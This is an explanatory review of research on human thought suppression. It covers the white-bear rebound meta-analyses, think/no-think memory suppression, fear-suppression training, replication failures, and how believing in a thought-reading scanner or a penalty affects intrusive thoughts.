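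Wang and colleagues deliberately excluded experiments with a free-thinking group. They argued that suppression and concentration both have a goal, so either can fail and produce the opposite of what the person wanted, whereas someone thinking freely has no goal to fail at. The exclusion makes sense for testing Wegner's theory, which predicts that both efforts go wrong under load. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to suppress a worry, because the alternative is usually to leave the worry alone, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether suppression is worse than that.

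The difference is easy to miss in summaries. Niczyporuk describes the standard white-bear experiment as one whose comparison group may think about anything. She concludes that suppressors usually have fewer target thoughts than that group, citing all three meta-analyses. The 2020 meta-analysis cannot support this claim because it excluded all such experiments. She also notes that other researchers, such as Salkovskis and Campbell, have reported the opposite result, known as immediate enhancement.

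Under load the effect changed sign, as Wang and colleagues had predicted. A randomly chosen suppressor had more target thoughts than a randomly chosen concentrator about 60% of the time. The averages with and without load differed by 1.73 (interval 1.19 to 2.26), so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

It's less clear that load is the explanation. Wang and colleagues noticed that the studies that found the effect under load mostly used measures other than people's own reports, such as colour naming. The only study with load that did not find it, by Magee and Zinbarg, had people report their thoughts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the type of measure may matter alongside load, since people may under-report forbidden thoughts to look as if they are following instructions. But some of the swing from −1.38 to +0.34 may come from the difference in measures rather than load,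 because people told to think about a bear will report far more bear thoughts than people told to suppress them, and a colour-naming task doesn't allow such a large gap.

An experiment that varies the load and keeps the measure the same does not have this problem. Wegner and Erber ran one in 1992, and suppression backfired only under the heavier load. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the other studies with load imposed it on every participant, so the pooled comparison is between separate sets of studies, not between people randomly assigned to work with or without load. The few experiments that varied load directly are better evidence that it matters than the pooled figure is.

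Very few studies have tested suppression under load. The seven comparisons cover 355 people, and Wang and colleagues name only four studies that found the effect, two of them by Wegner and his collaborators. The kinds of load also varied widely, from remembering numbers to answering against the clock to putting up with pain. The comparison group, who were concentrating on the target, were under load too and may have had trouble keeping it in mind. Suppose that load raises a suppressor's count of bear thoughts from 3 to 6 and lowers a concentrator's from 20 to 5. The suppressors would then have more bear thoughts than the concentrators, making d positive, but a person thinking freely under the same load might also have had 6. Wegner's theory predicts a positive d, but that result isn't enough to show that busy people would do better not to try to suppress a thought.

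### After suppression

The average rebound is small, and individual experiments are typically too small to detect it reliably. The 41 comparisons had about 40 people each on average. If the true d is 0.19, an experiment with two groups of 20 has roughly a 9% chance of a statistically significant result, and it would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance. With groups of 20, an observed d has to reach about 0.64 to be significant, more than three times the average. A small experiment that finds a significant rebound will therefore greatly exaggerate it, unless the true effect in that experiment is unusually large.

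So it isn't surprising that many researchers failed to find the rebound, and their failures alone don't show that it doesn't exist. Reversed results, where suppressors had fewer target thoughts afterwards, are more informative. Niczyporuk counted these using data from the earlier meta-analyses and found them in 18% of cases in the 2001 meta-analysis and 46% in the 2020 one. These counts include tiny reversals that could easily be chance.

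The 46% of results that were reversed in the 2020 data would be 19 of the 41 comparisons. Chance alone would reverse about 27% of results if every experiment had a true effect of 0.19 and about 40 people, and about half if there were no rebound anywhere. The observed share is closer to half, but the calculation assumes that the true effect was the same in every experiment, which it almost certainly wasn't.

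Meta-analysts measure such differences with I², an estimate of the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain. For the rebound it was 72%, which counts as high. Participants suppressed different things, including white bears, worries, former lovers, pain, tinnitus and thoughts of being thin. They included students, dental patients and women who had experienced sexual assault. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that the true effect varied between comparisons with a standard deviation of about 0.4, twice the average effect. If those effects follow a bell-shaped curve, the true effect of suppression in nearly a third of the experiments was to make the thought less frequent afterwards.

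With that much variation, about 35% of the results would be expected to be reversed, which is still below 46%. A few large rebounds may be pulling up the average while the typical experiment finds very little. The average of 0.19 therefore covers a mix of situations and may not be a good guide to any one of them.

Researchers have tried to find out who rebounds and who doesn't, with limited success. *The relationship between reported individual differences in thought suppression and rebound effect*, a student thesis from the University of Groningen, describes a 1993 study by Rutledge, Hollenberg and Hancock that compared people who rebounded with people who did not. The two groups differed in cognitive performance, which might mean that people with a strong visual memory find it harder to suppress an image such as a white bear. This is plausible, but chance could also produce such a difference.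 Even if suppression does nothing, some people will happen to think of bears more in the later period than others, and those people will differ from the rest in some way. According to the thesis, personally relevant thoughts, such as thoughts of an upcoming test, did not produce the rebound.

Wang and colleagues say in their abstract that the rebound appeared regardless of load. They had three comparisons to test this, covering 81 people, and the interval around their estimate runs from a large reversal to a large rebound, so the data neither show a rebound under load nor rule one out. They warn later in the paper that the estimate is unreliable.

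#### Three designs under one name

The pooled figure also combines three ways of measuring the rebound, each with its own weakness.

| Design | What the researchers compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Between participants | Two groups trying to think of the target in the second period, after one has suppressed it and the other has already tried to think of it | The comparison group has already spent a period on the topic and may have run out of things to think |
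| Cross-over | The suppressors' second period with the other group's first period | One group is further into the session and may be more tired, or more practised |
| Within participants | The same people before and after suppressing | Nobody goes through the session without suppressing, so any change over time looks like an effect of suppression |

Wang and colleagues discuss the problem with the cross-over design, which Wegner used in 1987, and advise caution about rebound figures from it. They don't give the same warning about the between-participants design, but it can also make suppressors appear to rebound if the comparison group runs out of things to say, as in the second mood experiment by Wenzlaff and colleagues.

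In all these designs, participants in the later period are trying to think of the target, so the pooled rebound does not establish that the thought returns without their trying.

Wang and colleagues say it is also unclear whether the rebound persists beyond the first ten minutes. Researchers have mostly measured it over a period as long as the suppression itself. In one study in their pool, Trinder and Salkovskis (1994) followed people's own intrusive thoughts outside the laboratory and concluded that long-term suppression increased them. Wegner, however, speculated that the search for distracters might become automatic with practice and so need less attention, which should make experienced suppressors harder to disrupt. When Wang and colleagues wrote, nobody had tested the effect of load in sessions longer than ten minutes or in repeated sessions.

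### Whether small studies exaggerate the rebound

Journals prefer striking results, so a small experiment that finds a large rebound is more likely to be published than one that finds nothing. This publication bias would make a meta-analysis of published work overestimate the effect. It should also make small published studies report larger effects than large ones, because a small experiment needs a large observed effect, often a lucky one, to reach significance, while a large experiment can reach it with a modest effect.

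Wang and colleagues used two methods to look for this trace and try to correct for it. The precision effect test (PET) plots each result against its standard error, a measure of the result's imprecision, and draws a line through the points. The line's value at a standard error of zero estimates what an infinitely large study would find. The second method, PEESE, does the same with the square of the standard error.

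For example, suppose that experiments with about 25 people have a standard error of 0.4 and an average d of 0.30, while experiments with about 100 people have a standard error of 0.2 and an average d of 0.05. The effect drops by 0.25 as the standard error halves. If the line continues to a standard error of zero, the effect drops by another 0.25 to −0.20, which is the PET estimate. PEESE gives −0.03 from the same numbers. Neither group of experiments found a reversal, and both estimates are negative only because the line extends beyond the data.

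The real results look similar for the rebound.

| Period | Load | Average d | After PEESE | After PET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression | No | −1.38 | −0.53 | −0.32 |
| During suppression | Yes | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| After suppression | Both combined | 0.19 | −0.07 | −0.18 |

The rebound is indistinguishable from zero after the PEESE correction and significantly reversed after the PET correction. Wang and colleagues reported the milder PEESE result because they followed a rule that prefers PEESE whenever PET gives a result distinguishable from zero. The advantage of suppressors over concentrators during suppression shrank a lot but remained after both corrections.

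Wang and colleagues replied that these corrections are not conclusive. Both methods assume that every study estimates the same true effect, and they become unreliable when studies differ as widely as these do. The corrections are also statistical predictions, which can't confirm that anybody withheld a result. Small studies may find larger effects even if no results were withheld, for instance because a researcher running 30 people one at a time can take more care over the instructions. Wang and colleagues thought it unwise to conclude from the corrections that the rebound doesn't exist, and called for large replications in several laboratories.

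The reply is right about the methods. For the three rebound comparisons under load, PET gives a corrected d of 3.53, which would mean that nearly every suppressor had more target thoughts than nearly every concentrator. That figure is not credible, and it shows how badly the method can go wrong with few studies. The estimate of −0.18 comes from many more comparisons, but it is still an extrapolation and weak evidence that suppression reduces a thought afterwards.

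But the large differences between studies are also a problem for the average of 0.19. Wang and colleagues got it from a random-effects model, which assumes that true effects differ between studies and so gives small studies nearly as much weight as large ones. They also reported fixed-effect averages, which give large studies much more weight. For the 38 rebound comparisons without load, this average was 0.03, with an interval of −0.04 to 0.10. (The table gives a fixed-effect average of 0.19 for all 41 comparisons, but this looks like a slip, since 38 of them average 0.03.) The 0.03 figure requires no extrapolation beyond the data, and it means that the more precise comparisons showed almost no rebound.

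So far, the pooled evidence suggests that the rebound is either very small or limited to conditions that researchers haven't identified. The more precise studies may happen to have used thoughts or methods that don't produce a rebound, since Abramowitz and colleagues found that both matter. To show this, researchers would have to predict which thoughts and methods produce a rebound and then find it where they predicted.

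### Relying on people's own counts

Most experiments on suppression depend on people noticing their thoughts and reporting them honestly. Niczyporuk, drawing on an earlier review by Purdon, points out that people may not agree on what counts as a bear thought. Some might ring the bell only when they picture a bear, while others might also ring it when they think about its teeth or remember that the instructions mentioned one. Remembering the instructions is part of trying to follow them, so a conscientious person could report many bear thoughts without ever picturing a bear.

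People may also want to do well or may resent the instructions, and either could change how many thoughts they report. During suppression, someone who wants to do well has a reason not to report a bear thought, while someone told to think of bears has a reason to report as many as possible. This pushes d in the negative direction and makes suppression look more effective than it is. In the later period both groups have the same instruction, so the wish to do well should affect them about equally and mostly cancel out. Resentment might not cancel, because only one group was told not to think of something.

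Objective measures avoid some of these problems, but they measure how accessible a thought is, which, as the previous section explained, isn't consistently related to how many thoughts people report. The pooled figures don't help much here, because when a study had both kinds of measure, Wang and colleagues used the direct reports. Giuliano and Wicha, for example, recorded electrical responses in the brain and asked people how often the target came to mind, but only the reports went into the meta-analysis.

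### The most recent tests

Niczyporuk has since retested the white-bear task herself, in a paper published online by *Consciousness and Cognition* on 22 September 2026. According to Villellas (2026), in *Psychology says suppressing thoughts doesn't have to backfire*, she added a preliminary phase before the suppression phase, which she says earlier studies often left out. People suppressed the thought while they were trying to, and it did not rebound afterwards. Nor was the thought more accessible, contrary to Wegner's theory, and its accessibility was unrelated to how often people reported it. She concluded that motivation explains the task's results better than a monitor does.

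One weakness of the original work is that the plain suppressors in the second 1987 experiment may simply have been readier to ring the bell. Researchers can check whether groups differ from the start by adding a preliminary phase, in which they count each person's thoughts before anyone suppresses anything.

Niczyporuk used a Bayesian analysis, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent. An ordinary significance test can't do this well, because a non-significant result may only mean that the experiment was too small. A Bayesian analysis compares the probability of the data if there is no rebound with their probability if there is one. The ratio of the two is called a Bayes factor, and by a common convention a ratio of at least ten is strong evidence. Villellas reports that the evidence against a rebound was strong.

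The strength of this evidence depends on the size of rebound she tested against, because the ratio requires an assumption about how big the effect would be if it existed. The same data can count strongly against a medium-sized rebound, such as a d of 0.5, while barely distinguishing a d of 0.19 from zero. So the retest is strong evidence against the idea that suppression reliably makes a thought much more frequent, but it could have missed a tiny rebound, or one that appears only with certain thoughts. It is also a single study by a researcher who had already argued in print that the evidence for the rebound was weak. Wegner was similarly invested in the opposite conclusion, and four of the 31 studies in the 2020 meta-analysis came from his group, so independent replications of both researchers' results would be useful.

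Students at Groningen have also attempted replications. In a bachelor's thesis, *A Replication of the White Bear Experiment*, Stefanova (2025) investigated whether working memory capacity changes the relation between suppression and rebound. The question makes sense if load matters, since people with more capacity should have more attention left for finding distracters. But bachelor's theses don't go through journal peer review, and student projects seldom have the hundreds of participants needed to detect a small rebound. These theses should carry very little weight beside the meta-analyses.

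A much larger test has been in preparation since 2022. Deming Wang of James Cook University in Singapore, the lead author of the 2020 meta-analysis, organised it as a registered replication report, in which many laboratories follow the same protocol and a journal agrees, before anyone collects data, to publish the results. The Association for Psychological Science (APS) advertised for laboratories in its *Invitation to Participate in a Multilab Registered Replication Report*. Each laboratory had to test at least 80 people in each of two experiments within 12 months. By mid-December 2022, 27 laboratories had expressed interest, and the organisers wanted 50. Three years later, Niczyporuk's review of the white-bear literature included no results from the project.

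If the project reaches close to its planned size, its average will be far more precise than any now available. Fifty laboratories with 80 people each would provide 4,000 people per experiment. With two equal groups and no differences between laboratories, the 95% interval would extend about 0.06 on either side of the estimate. With only the 27 laboratories that had already shown interest, it would extend about 0.08, still precise enough to clearly distinguish a rebound of 0.19 from none. Because the journal accepted the plan in advance, a null result would be as publishable as a positive one, and nobody would need to estimate how many experiments had gone unpublished.

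## Evidence that suppression can weaken a memory

The rebound in the white-bear experiments is small at best, and other experiments suggest that suppression can weaken a memory. In 2001 the psychologists Michael Anderson and Collin Green reported that people who repeatedly stopped a memory from coming to mind when they saw a reminder were later less able to recall it. If so, someone who needs to keep a thought away could weaken it with practice. But this effect is also small, and psychologists disagree about how well it replicates.

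### The think/no-think task

In Anderson and Green's think/no-think task, a person learns pairs of words, such as "beach" and "Africa", until the first word (the cue) reliably brings back the second. The experimenter then shows some of the cues again, one at a time. For some, the person has to recall the partner. For others, the person looks at the cue but tries to stop the partner from coming to mind, which is called retrieval suppression. The remaining pairs don't appear in this phase and serve as the baseline. Finally, in a surprise test, the person sees every cue and tries to recall every partner.

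Wolsink, Jacob and Merz (2026), in *Memory Suppression Does Not Slow Down, but Retrieval Practice Speeds Up*, ran a typical version with 80 people, mostly undergraduates. They first had to learn at least 24 of 30 German word pairs, which took about seven rounds of testing on average. They then saw ten cues in green, for which they said the partner word aloud, and ten in red, for which they blocked it out. Each cue appeared ten times, for four seconds at a time.

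In the final test, people usually recall the practised words best, the baseline words next and the blocked words worst. The gap between the baseline and the blocked words is called suppression-induced forgetting. Lack of practice alone would not explain this gap, because the baseline words have not been mentioned since the learning phase either. People have also seen the cues for the blocked words ten times, and reminders ordinarily help memory.

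Niczyporuk notes in her review that the forgetting persisted when experimenters paid people for each word they recalled, which suggests that people weren't just withholding the blocked words to look obedient. Experimenters also test some people with a new cue, such as "insect – r...?" for "roach", to check whether suppression weakens the memory itself or only its link to the original cue. People usually recall fewer blocked words on this test too, though the effect is less robust. This result fits a weakened memory better than a broken link.

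### The brain mechanism and the amnesic shadow

Anderson and his colleagues think that people block a memory in much the same way as they stop a movement they are about to make. Brain scans during the task show more activity in parts of the right prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in control, and below-baseline activity in the hippocampus, which the brain needs to retrieve memories of events. They propose that the prefrontal cortex sends a signal that reduces activity in the hippocampus, so retrieval fails. The strength of the two regions' responses while a person is blocking words predicts how well they do on the final test.

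If the signal turns down the hippocampus as a whole, it should affect more than the blocked word. Experimenters have tested this by showing people unrelated material during the task. People later remember this material less well if it appeared close in time to a cue whose partner they were blocking, an effect researchers call the amnesic shadow. A person who spends much of the day blocking thoughts might therefore remember less of that day, a possibility the white-bear literature doesn't consider. This extrapolates from laboratory sessions in which the blocking lasts seconds at a time.

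*Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, a recent review, warns against treating this one pathway as the cause of every case of suppression-induced forgetting. Interference could also cause it. Someone who sees a red cue might think of a word they have just been practising, and that word could get in the way of the blocked one. In *Intentional forgetting needs intentional remembering*, 39 people did the standard task and 40 did a version with no words to practise, and only the standard task produced forgetting.

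That is a serious challenge, because it would mean that trying to block a memory weakens it only if the person is also recalling other things. But the groups were small. The average effect in a 2021 meta-analysis by Stramaccia and colleagues was a d of 0.28. If that is the true effect, a group of 40 people has only about a 40% chance of showing it, so its absence from one group may be due to chance. The interference account also doesn't easily explain the amnesic shadow, because the unrelated material wasn't competing with any practised word.

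### Training people to suppress their fears

Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, used the method on people's own fears. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they worked over video with 120 adults from 16 countries. Each person listed 20 feared future events, 36 neutral ones and 20 hopes. For each one, they gave a cue word and one detail they usually imagined.

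Mamat and Anderson randomly assigned 61 people to block fears and 59 to block neutral events. Over three days of training, people saw cues for some of the events on their lists, for four seconds at a time. When a cue was red, they first recognised the event and then stopped any thought or image of it. When a cue was green, they imagined the event vividly. By the end, they had blocked each red-cued event 36 times. Events on their lists that never came up in training served as the baseline.

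Immediately after training, people recalled fewer details of the blocked events than of the baseline events, and found the blocked events less vivid and less upsetting. Mamat and Anderson then looked for individuals who had rebounded, because an average can hide them. Six of the 61 people found their blocked fears more vivid than before training, but five found their baseline fears more vivid, so blocking a fear added almost nothing to the risk. The most intense fears did not rebound either, and they lost more vividness than milder ones.

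The effects on symptoms are less clear. Both groups worried less and had less negative emotion after training, so blocking fears in particular can't explain those gains. The people who had blocked fears also became less depressed and reported greater well-being. They improved more than the other group on an index combining six measures, but the difference was barely significant (p = .045). Their risk of becoming more depressed was 57% lower than the other group's, with an interval from 22% to 77%.

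The control group may not have fully ruled out placebo effects. Both groups had the same contact with an experimenter and the same amount of practice, but people who spent three days blocking thoughts of a feared event probably expected more relief than people who blocked thoughts of a neutral one.

#### After three months

Three months later, the forgetting had gone, and people recalled the details of the blocked fears about as well as those of the baseline fears. There was no rebound either. In the group that had blocked fears, 14 people found those fears more vivid than before training, while 21 found the baseline fears more vivid, but the difference was not significant.

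This is useful evidence against the clinical warning that suppressed fears return stronger. It is weaker evidence about rebound in the white-bear sense, because most people had not stopped suppressing. Among participants, 82% said they had used suppression on the trained fears in the meantime. The test immediately after training found no rebound, and it comes closer to the white-bear design because people had finished blocking the fears and now had to recall them.

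The benefits had also faded for the sample as a whole, and the two groups no longer differed on the combined index. People who had blocked fears were still less depressed than before training, while the other group was not, but this is weaker evidence than a direct difference between the groups. Mamat and Anderson also modeled how each symptom changed over time. Of the models for the separate measures, only the one for depression produced a usable estimate, and it showed depression falling faster in the group that had blocked fears.

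The lasting gains were mostly among people who had started out anxious. Among those who blocked fears, higher initial anxiety was associated with greater improvement after three months (a correlation of −.49, where negative scores mean improvement). The correlation in the control group was only .05, which suggests that the pattern was not just extreme scores drifting back towards the average, since that should have happened in both groups.

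This result is surprising, because people with clinical or near-clinical symptoms seem to be worse at the think/no-think task. Stramaccia and colleagues' 2021 meta-analysis found no significant forgetting among them. Mamat and Anderson suggest that part of the difficulty may be inexperience or a belief that suppression can't work, and that training could change both. Their participants rated their success at blocking fears 2.7 out of 5 in the first session and 4.5 by the last, and 73% were surprised or very surprised that they could do it. But only 23 people in the fear-blocking group were anxious enough to cause clinical concern and only 11 probably had post-traumatic stress disorder, so somebody needs to repeat the study with patients.

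### Replications of the forgetting effect

*Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* (Clark, Todorovic and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that pools 500 effects from 120 studies, is the largest summary of the evidence. The average effect size (d) is between about 0.20 and 0.40, depending on the test. When given the original cues, people recalled about 6% fewer blocked words than baseline words, or roughly half a word fewer for someone who blocked ten.

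An effect that small is easy to miss, and some laboratories have failed to find it from early on. *Failures to find suppression of episodic memories in the think/no-think paradigm*, by Bulevich, Roediger and colleagues, reports three experiments designed to replicate the 2001 result. Niczyporuk counts several more failures but says they make up a much smaller share of the literature than failures to find a rebound. She also finds fewer signs of publication bias. Clark and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that results vary a great deal between studies, as Wang and colleagues did for the rebound. Anderson is one of Clark's co-authors, so independent replications are valuable, as they are for Wegner's work on the rebound.

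In *Suppression-induced forgetting*, Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues (2023) tested 150 people online with an experimenter present and found no forgetting. They had fixed their plan before collecting the data.

| Final test | d | 95% interval | Bayes factor in favour of no forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cue | 0.03 | −0.13 to 0.20 | 7.84 |
| New cue | 0.06 | −0.12 to 0.24 | 5.71 |

Both Bayes factors are below ten, so the evidence against forgetting isn't strong. The upper ends of the intervals just reach the bottom of the range in the meta-analysis, so the result rules out a medium-sized effect in this setting but not a very small one.

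Wiechert and colleagues cautioned that the online format might have been responsible for their result. According to Herholz's master's thesis, *Suppression-Induced Forgetting Online and In-Person*, the same group found significant forgetting when they ran the task in a laboratory. But Mamat and Anderson found forgetting in an online study, so the format can't be the whole explanation. Their participants blocked each personal event 36 times. Clark and colleagues found that forgetting tends to be larger with more repetitions, at least when the final test uses the original cues, and larger for personal memories and worries than for words or pictures. Someone trying to shut out a worry is therefore closer to the conditions in which the effect is largest.

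Wolsink and colleagues found only weak evidence of the effect in the laboratory. People recalled 87% of the blocked words and 89% of the baseline words. The difference was just significant (p = .040), but the data were about equally probable with and without an effect (a Bayes factor of 0.89). Each person had learned about eight words of each kind, so they recalled roughly a quarter of a word fewer when the words had been blocked. The researchers had suspected that counting words was too crude and that suppression might show up as slower recall. People recalled the blocked words about a quarter of a second more slowly, relative to each person's earlier speed, but the times varied so much that the difference wasn't reliable.

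Defenders of the effect can point to conditions that weaken it, such as tiredness, too little sleep or not following the instructions. In the Bochum study, 45 of the 80 people expected a memory test and so might have secretly kept the blocked words in mind, although an earlier study found that expecting the test made no difference to the forgetting. These explanations are reasonable, but they can excuse any null result, as can the claim that a load was too light to cause a rebound. Researchers could avoid this by screening people for sleep and checking that they understand the instructions before the blocking begins, and by deciding in advance whom to exclude.

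A large replication across many laboratories could settle the average size of the effect. According to *Controlling unwanted memories* (2021), a web page about the project, one group of people thinks of a substitute word when they see a red cue, and another simply avoids thinking of the cue's partner. Kevin van Schie of Tilburg University presented the project in Barcelona in May 2026, in a talk listed as *Controlling Unwanted Memories*, but the programme doesn't give an effect size. APS's *Forgetting By Design* (2026), the summary of the session, concludes that memory suppression "can be observed, yet remains a context-sensitive process". That suggests the organisers don't think the effect has vanished, but the summary covers several studies, so it can't show what the replication found.

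### Why the two tasks can disagree

Forgetting and rebound sound like opposite results, but the tasks that produce them differ in several ways.

| | White-bear task | Think/no-think task |
|---|---|---|
| What the person avoids | One topic | About a dozen learned words |
| How long at a stretch | Several minutes | A few seconds, after a cue |
| Whether the instruction names it | Yes | No |
| What the experimenter measures afterwards | How often the thought comes | Whether the person can recall the word |

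The duration probably matters most. In the think/no-think task, a cue tells people when to suppress, and when it disappears they can stop looking out for "Africa". Someone avoiding thoughts of a white bear has no such cue, and because the thought could come at any time, they have to keep checking for it throughout the five minutes. If Wegner is right that checking for a thought makes it more accessible, the white-bear task gives this far more opportunity to happen. A person who must keep a thought out of mind for as long as a scanner is running also has to keep checking, so the more favorable results from the think/no-think task may not apply to them.

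The measures also differ enough that both results could be true of the same person. People don't forget what a white bear is after five minutes of suppression, so the white-bear task can only measure how often the idea comes up. The think/no-think task measures whether people can retrieve a link they learned earlier in the session. A man might recall fewer details of an argument with his brother when asked about it and still find that the argument comes to mind every evening.

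Anderson and Huddleston suggested that the main fault in the white-bear task is that the instruction names the forbidden thought, so people have to remember what they are avoiding. Niczyporuk accepts that naming the target activates it, but she doesn't think this disqualifies the task, because people with unwanted thoughts usually know exactly what they want to avoid. She adds that people in the white-bear task do manage to suppress the thought while they are trying. That reply is weaker than it looks, because the comparison group in the pooled studies was mostly trying to think of the bear. Her better reply is that in the think/no-think task the paired word sometimes slips into mind, at which point the person knows precisely what to avoid, and pushing it out can still lead to forgetting.

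Some evidence also suggests that the two tasks draw on the same ability. Niczyporuk and Nęcka found that people who had more intrusions in the white-bear task also had more in the think/no-think task, at least during its practice phase. Brain scans show partly overlapping activity. In a 2026 conference poster, *Maintenance suppression and retrieval suppression share common neural mechanisms*, Jerinic-Brodeur, Bretton and colleagues report that pushing out a thought already in mind and stopping a memory from coming to mind share neural mechanisms. If the tasks do draw on the same ability, they may differ mainly in how people must use it and for how long.

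#### The 2024 critique of the white-bear instructions

Mamat, Levy and Bayley (2024), in *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, argue that the white-bear experiments never showed that suppression itself backfires. People told to "try not to think" of the bear could do so by blocking all thoughts, thinking of a pink elephant, humming a tune in their heads or daydreaming about dinner. These methods take different amounts of effort and may not work equally well. Nobody checked which one people used, or whether they were still trying after the first minute. The instructions also told people to ring a bell "every time" the bear came to mind, which may have led them to expect failure.

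The 1987 Volkswagen condition supports the point about methods, since a single fixed substitute reduced the rebound. That point limits what the experiments show about suppression in general, but it doesn't explain the rebound away. People suppressing a thought in ordinary life also choose their own method, usually without deliberating, so an ambiguous instruction may be a good model of what they do. The bell instruction can't easily explain the rebound either, since people who hadn't suppressed the thought received the same instruction.

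Mamat and colleagues also object to the experiments with a cognitive load. In the word-association experiment, people had to avoid a word while listening to prompts and answering them. Switching between tasks interrupts whatever a person was doing to suppress the word, and returning to the first task further impairs performance. Some evidence also suggests that switching improves memory for things irrelevant to the current task. The failures under load might therefore come from switching, and Mamat and colleagues predict that suppression would not backfire under a load that requires no switching.

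Wegner could accept part of this, because in his theory load works by interrupting the search for distracters. The disagreement is about what happens after the interruption. If switching only interrupts suppression, people under load should do about as badly as people who aren't trying to suppress the word, and no worse, unless switching itself makes the word more accessible. The results of Wallaert and colleagues are hard to explain by switching alone, because remembering nine digits made suppression harder under their standard instruction but not under the permissive one.

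The experiments Mamat and colleagues discuss did not test their prediction about switching. Researchers could test it together with the effect of continuously watching for a thought by having everyone learn the same words. One group would block a word only when its cue appeared, and another would keep it out of mind for five minutes with no cue. Half of each group would also work under a load that didn't require switching tasks, such as steady background noise. If watching for a thought brings it back, the group with no cue should have more intrusions afterwards, even though both groups avoided the same word.

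## What being watched adds to suppression

Wegner's monitor works inside the mind, and it starts checking for a thought because the person intends to keep that thought out. A scanner reads the mind from outside and can look for the same thought whatever the person intends. The phrase "monitored thought" covers both, but a scanner doesn't necessarily affect a thought the way the monitor does.

In Wegner's account, a person's own monitoring for an unwanted thought is enough to bring it back. The students in Wegner and colleagues' experiment, who rang a bell whenever they thought of a white bear, could not suppress the thought even though no machine was reading their minds. A scanner that only reads thoughts does not make an idea more accessible. It can change what people think only through their beliefs about it or through someone who acts on its readings. The table lists the ways this might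 happen and whether anyone has tested them on people who believed a machine could detect their thoughts.

| What the person does | Probable effect on the target thought | Evidence from people who believed in a scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to keep the thought out | The monitor starts | Tested: belief in the device, or a penalty, led to more effort at control |
| Fears a penalty | More effort, but less attention to spare for it | Tested: more intrusions in one experiment, and in another only among some people |
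| Keeps checking for what the scanner might find | The checking primes the thought | Inferred |
| Resents the ban | The person wants the thought more | Inferred from experiments without a scanner |
| Blames the situation for intrusions | Fewer intrusions | Inferred from experiments without a scanner |
| Hears an alarm at each intrusion | The alarm is a fresh reminder | Inferred |

### A scan nobody knows about

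Suppose a scanner searches a woman's thoughts for white bears while she eats lunch, and nobody tells her. She isn't trying to avoid the thought, so no mental monitor starts checking for it. She also collects no distracters, has no ban to resent, and has no failed attempts that could lead her to infer a secret wish to think about bears. So under every explanation of rebound in the earlier sections, the scan should make no difference. If she were already suppressing thoughts of bears for her own reasons, any rebound would have happened without the scanner.

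The prediction holds only as long as the scan results don't affect what happens to her. If someone asks her about bears whenever the scanner detects a thought of one, she will soon think about them often. The prediction also fails if she suspects she is being scanned, because she will act on that suspicion whether or not it is true.

Psychologists have good evidence that believing a machine can read your thoughts can affect you even if it can't. All the thought-reading machines in the experiments below were fakes, and in one experiment the machine was switched off. Those experiments did not test a working scanner that people did not know about, so the claim that one would have no effect on them is an inference from theory, though a fairly safe one.

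### A known scan with an unnamed target

Someone who knows that a scanner is looking for something, but not what, has nothing definite to suppress. Their own monitor has only a vague target, such as whatever the scanner's operators might object to. A search that broad should prime any one thought only weakly, as Wegner expected for people who are concentrating, so an unexplained scan shouldn't cause much rebound of any particular thought.

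People will probably guess that a scan is looking for whatever they would least like anyone to find, so the same scan might lead one man to suppress thoughts of an affair and another to suppress thoughts of an unpaid debt. An experimenter who counted intrusions of only one chosen thought across the whole group would miss this, because the extra intrusions would concern something different for each person.

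The nearest experiment targeted negative thoughts in general. The MCT Institute's *The effect of thought importance on stress responses* (2018) summarises a study in which Capobianco, Morrison and Wells told all participants that an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity, would detect negative thoughts. They told one group that a negative thought might set off a burst of loud noise, and the other that the noise might come at random. Both groups also went through a standard laboratory stress procedure. Their skin conductance, a sign of arousal, did not differ significantly, which is weak evidence that tying a penalty to a broad class of thoughts adds little bodily stress. The result doesn't show whether the threat made negative thoughts more frequent, and the stress procedure may have raised arousal so much in both groups that the threat could add nothing.

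### A named target with a penalty

Here too the comparison group has to hear the target named, but it is harder to separate the effect of the scanner from the effect of the penalty. Someone who believes that a machine can detect thoughts of apples, but that detection has no consequences, has little reason to avoid thinking of them.

#### The apple experiment

In *Thought–action fusion as a causal factor in the development of intrusions*, Rassin, Merckelbach and colleagues (1999) tested whether thought–action fusion could cause unwanted thoughts. Thought–action fusion is the tendency to treat a thought as equivalent to an act, for instance by believing that imagining an accident makes it more likely. It is common in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). The researchers gave 19 people a sham EEG, told them it could pick up the word "apple", and warned that thinking of the word could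 give someone else an electric shock.

After 15 minutes in the laboratory, these people and 26 controls answered a short questionnaire. Those who had heard about the shocks reported more thoughts of apples, more discomfort, and more resistance to the thoughts.

To tell whether the scanner or the penalty was responsible, we need to know what the experimenters told the controls, and later accounts conflict. According to Sillence's *An experimental manipulation of thought-action fusion in children* (2010), the experimenters told the controls that the apparatus could pick up their thoughts and that they could think of anything, including apples. Hezel, Stewart and colleagues write in *Clarifying the thought-action fusion bias in obsessive-compulsive disorder* that the experimenters simply told the controls not to think of an apple.

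If Sillence is right, both groups believed in the scanner and differed only in the threat of shocks. The controls were also free to think of anything, so the extra apple thoughts would be a case of immediate enhancement, which has mostly not appeared in the pooled studies. In 2005, Rassin, Muris and colleagues at the same laboratory compared the two usual control instructions. Telling people to think about the target increased target thoughts, but letting them think of anything did not, so free-thinking controls would give a fair baseline.

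If Hezel and colleagues are right, both groups were trying to avoid apples, and the experiment shows that people who are afraid of hurting someone do worse at this than people following an ordinary instruction. Their account opens by saying that the experimenters explained the EEG to participants in general. Read literally, it also has both groups believing in the scanner, so the penalty made the difference. The effects of the scanner and the penalty would be impossible to separate only if the controls had heard nothing about a thought-reading machine. Sillence's version is more specific and seems somewhat likelier. The experiment doesn't show, on any of these readings, that a scanner without a penalty causes intrusions.

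People could also cancel a shock by pressing a button after thinking of an apple, according to both later accounts. Hezel and colleagues add that people had only a couple of seconds to do so. People pressed the button after about half of their apple thoughts. To press it in time, they had to notice each thought almost as it arrived, so they had a strong reason to keep checking their own minds. If checking for a thought primes it, the button may have caused some of the intrusions. People who are checking may also notice and remember more of the thoughts they would have had anyway, and so report more of them afterwards.

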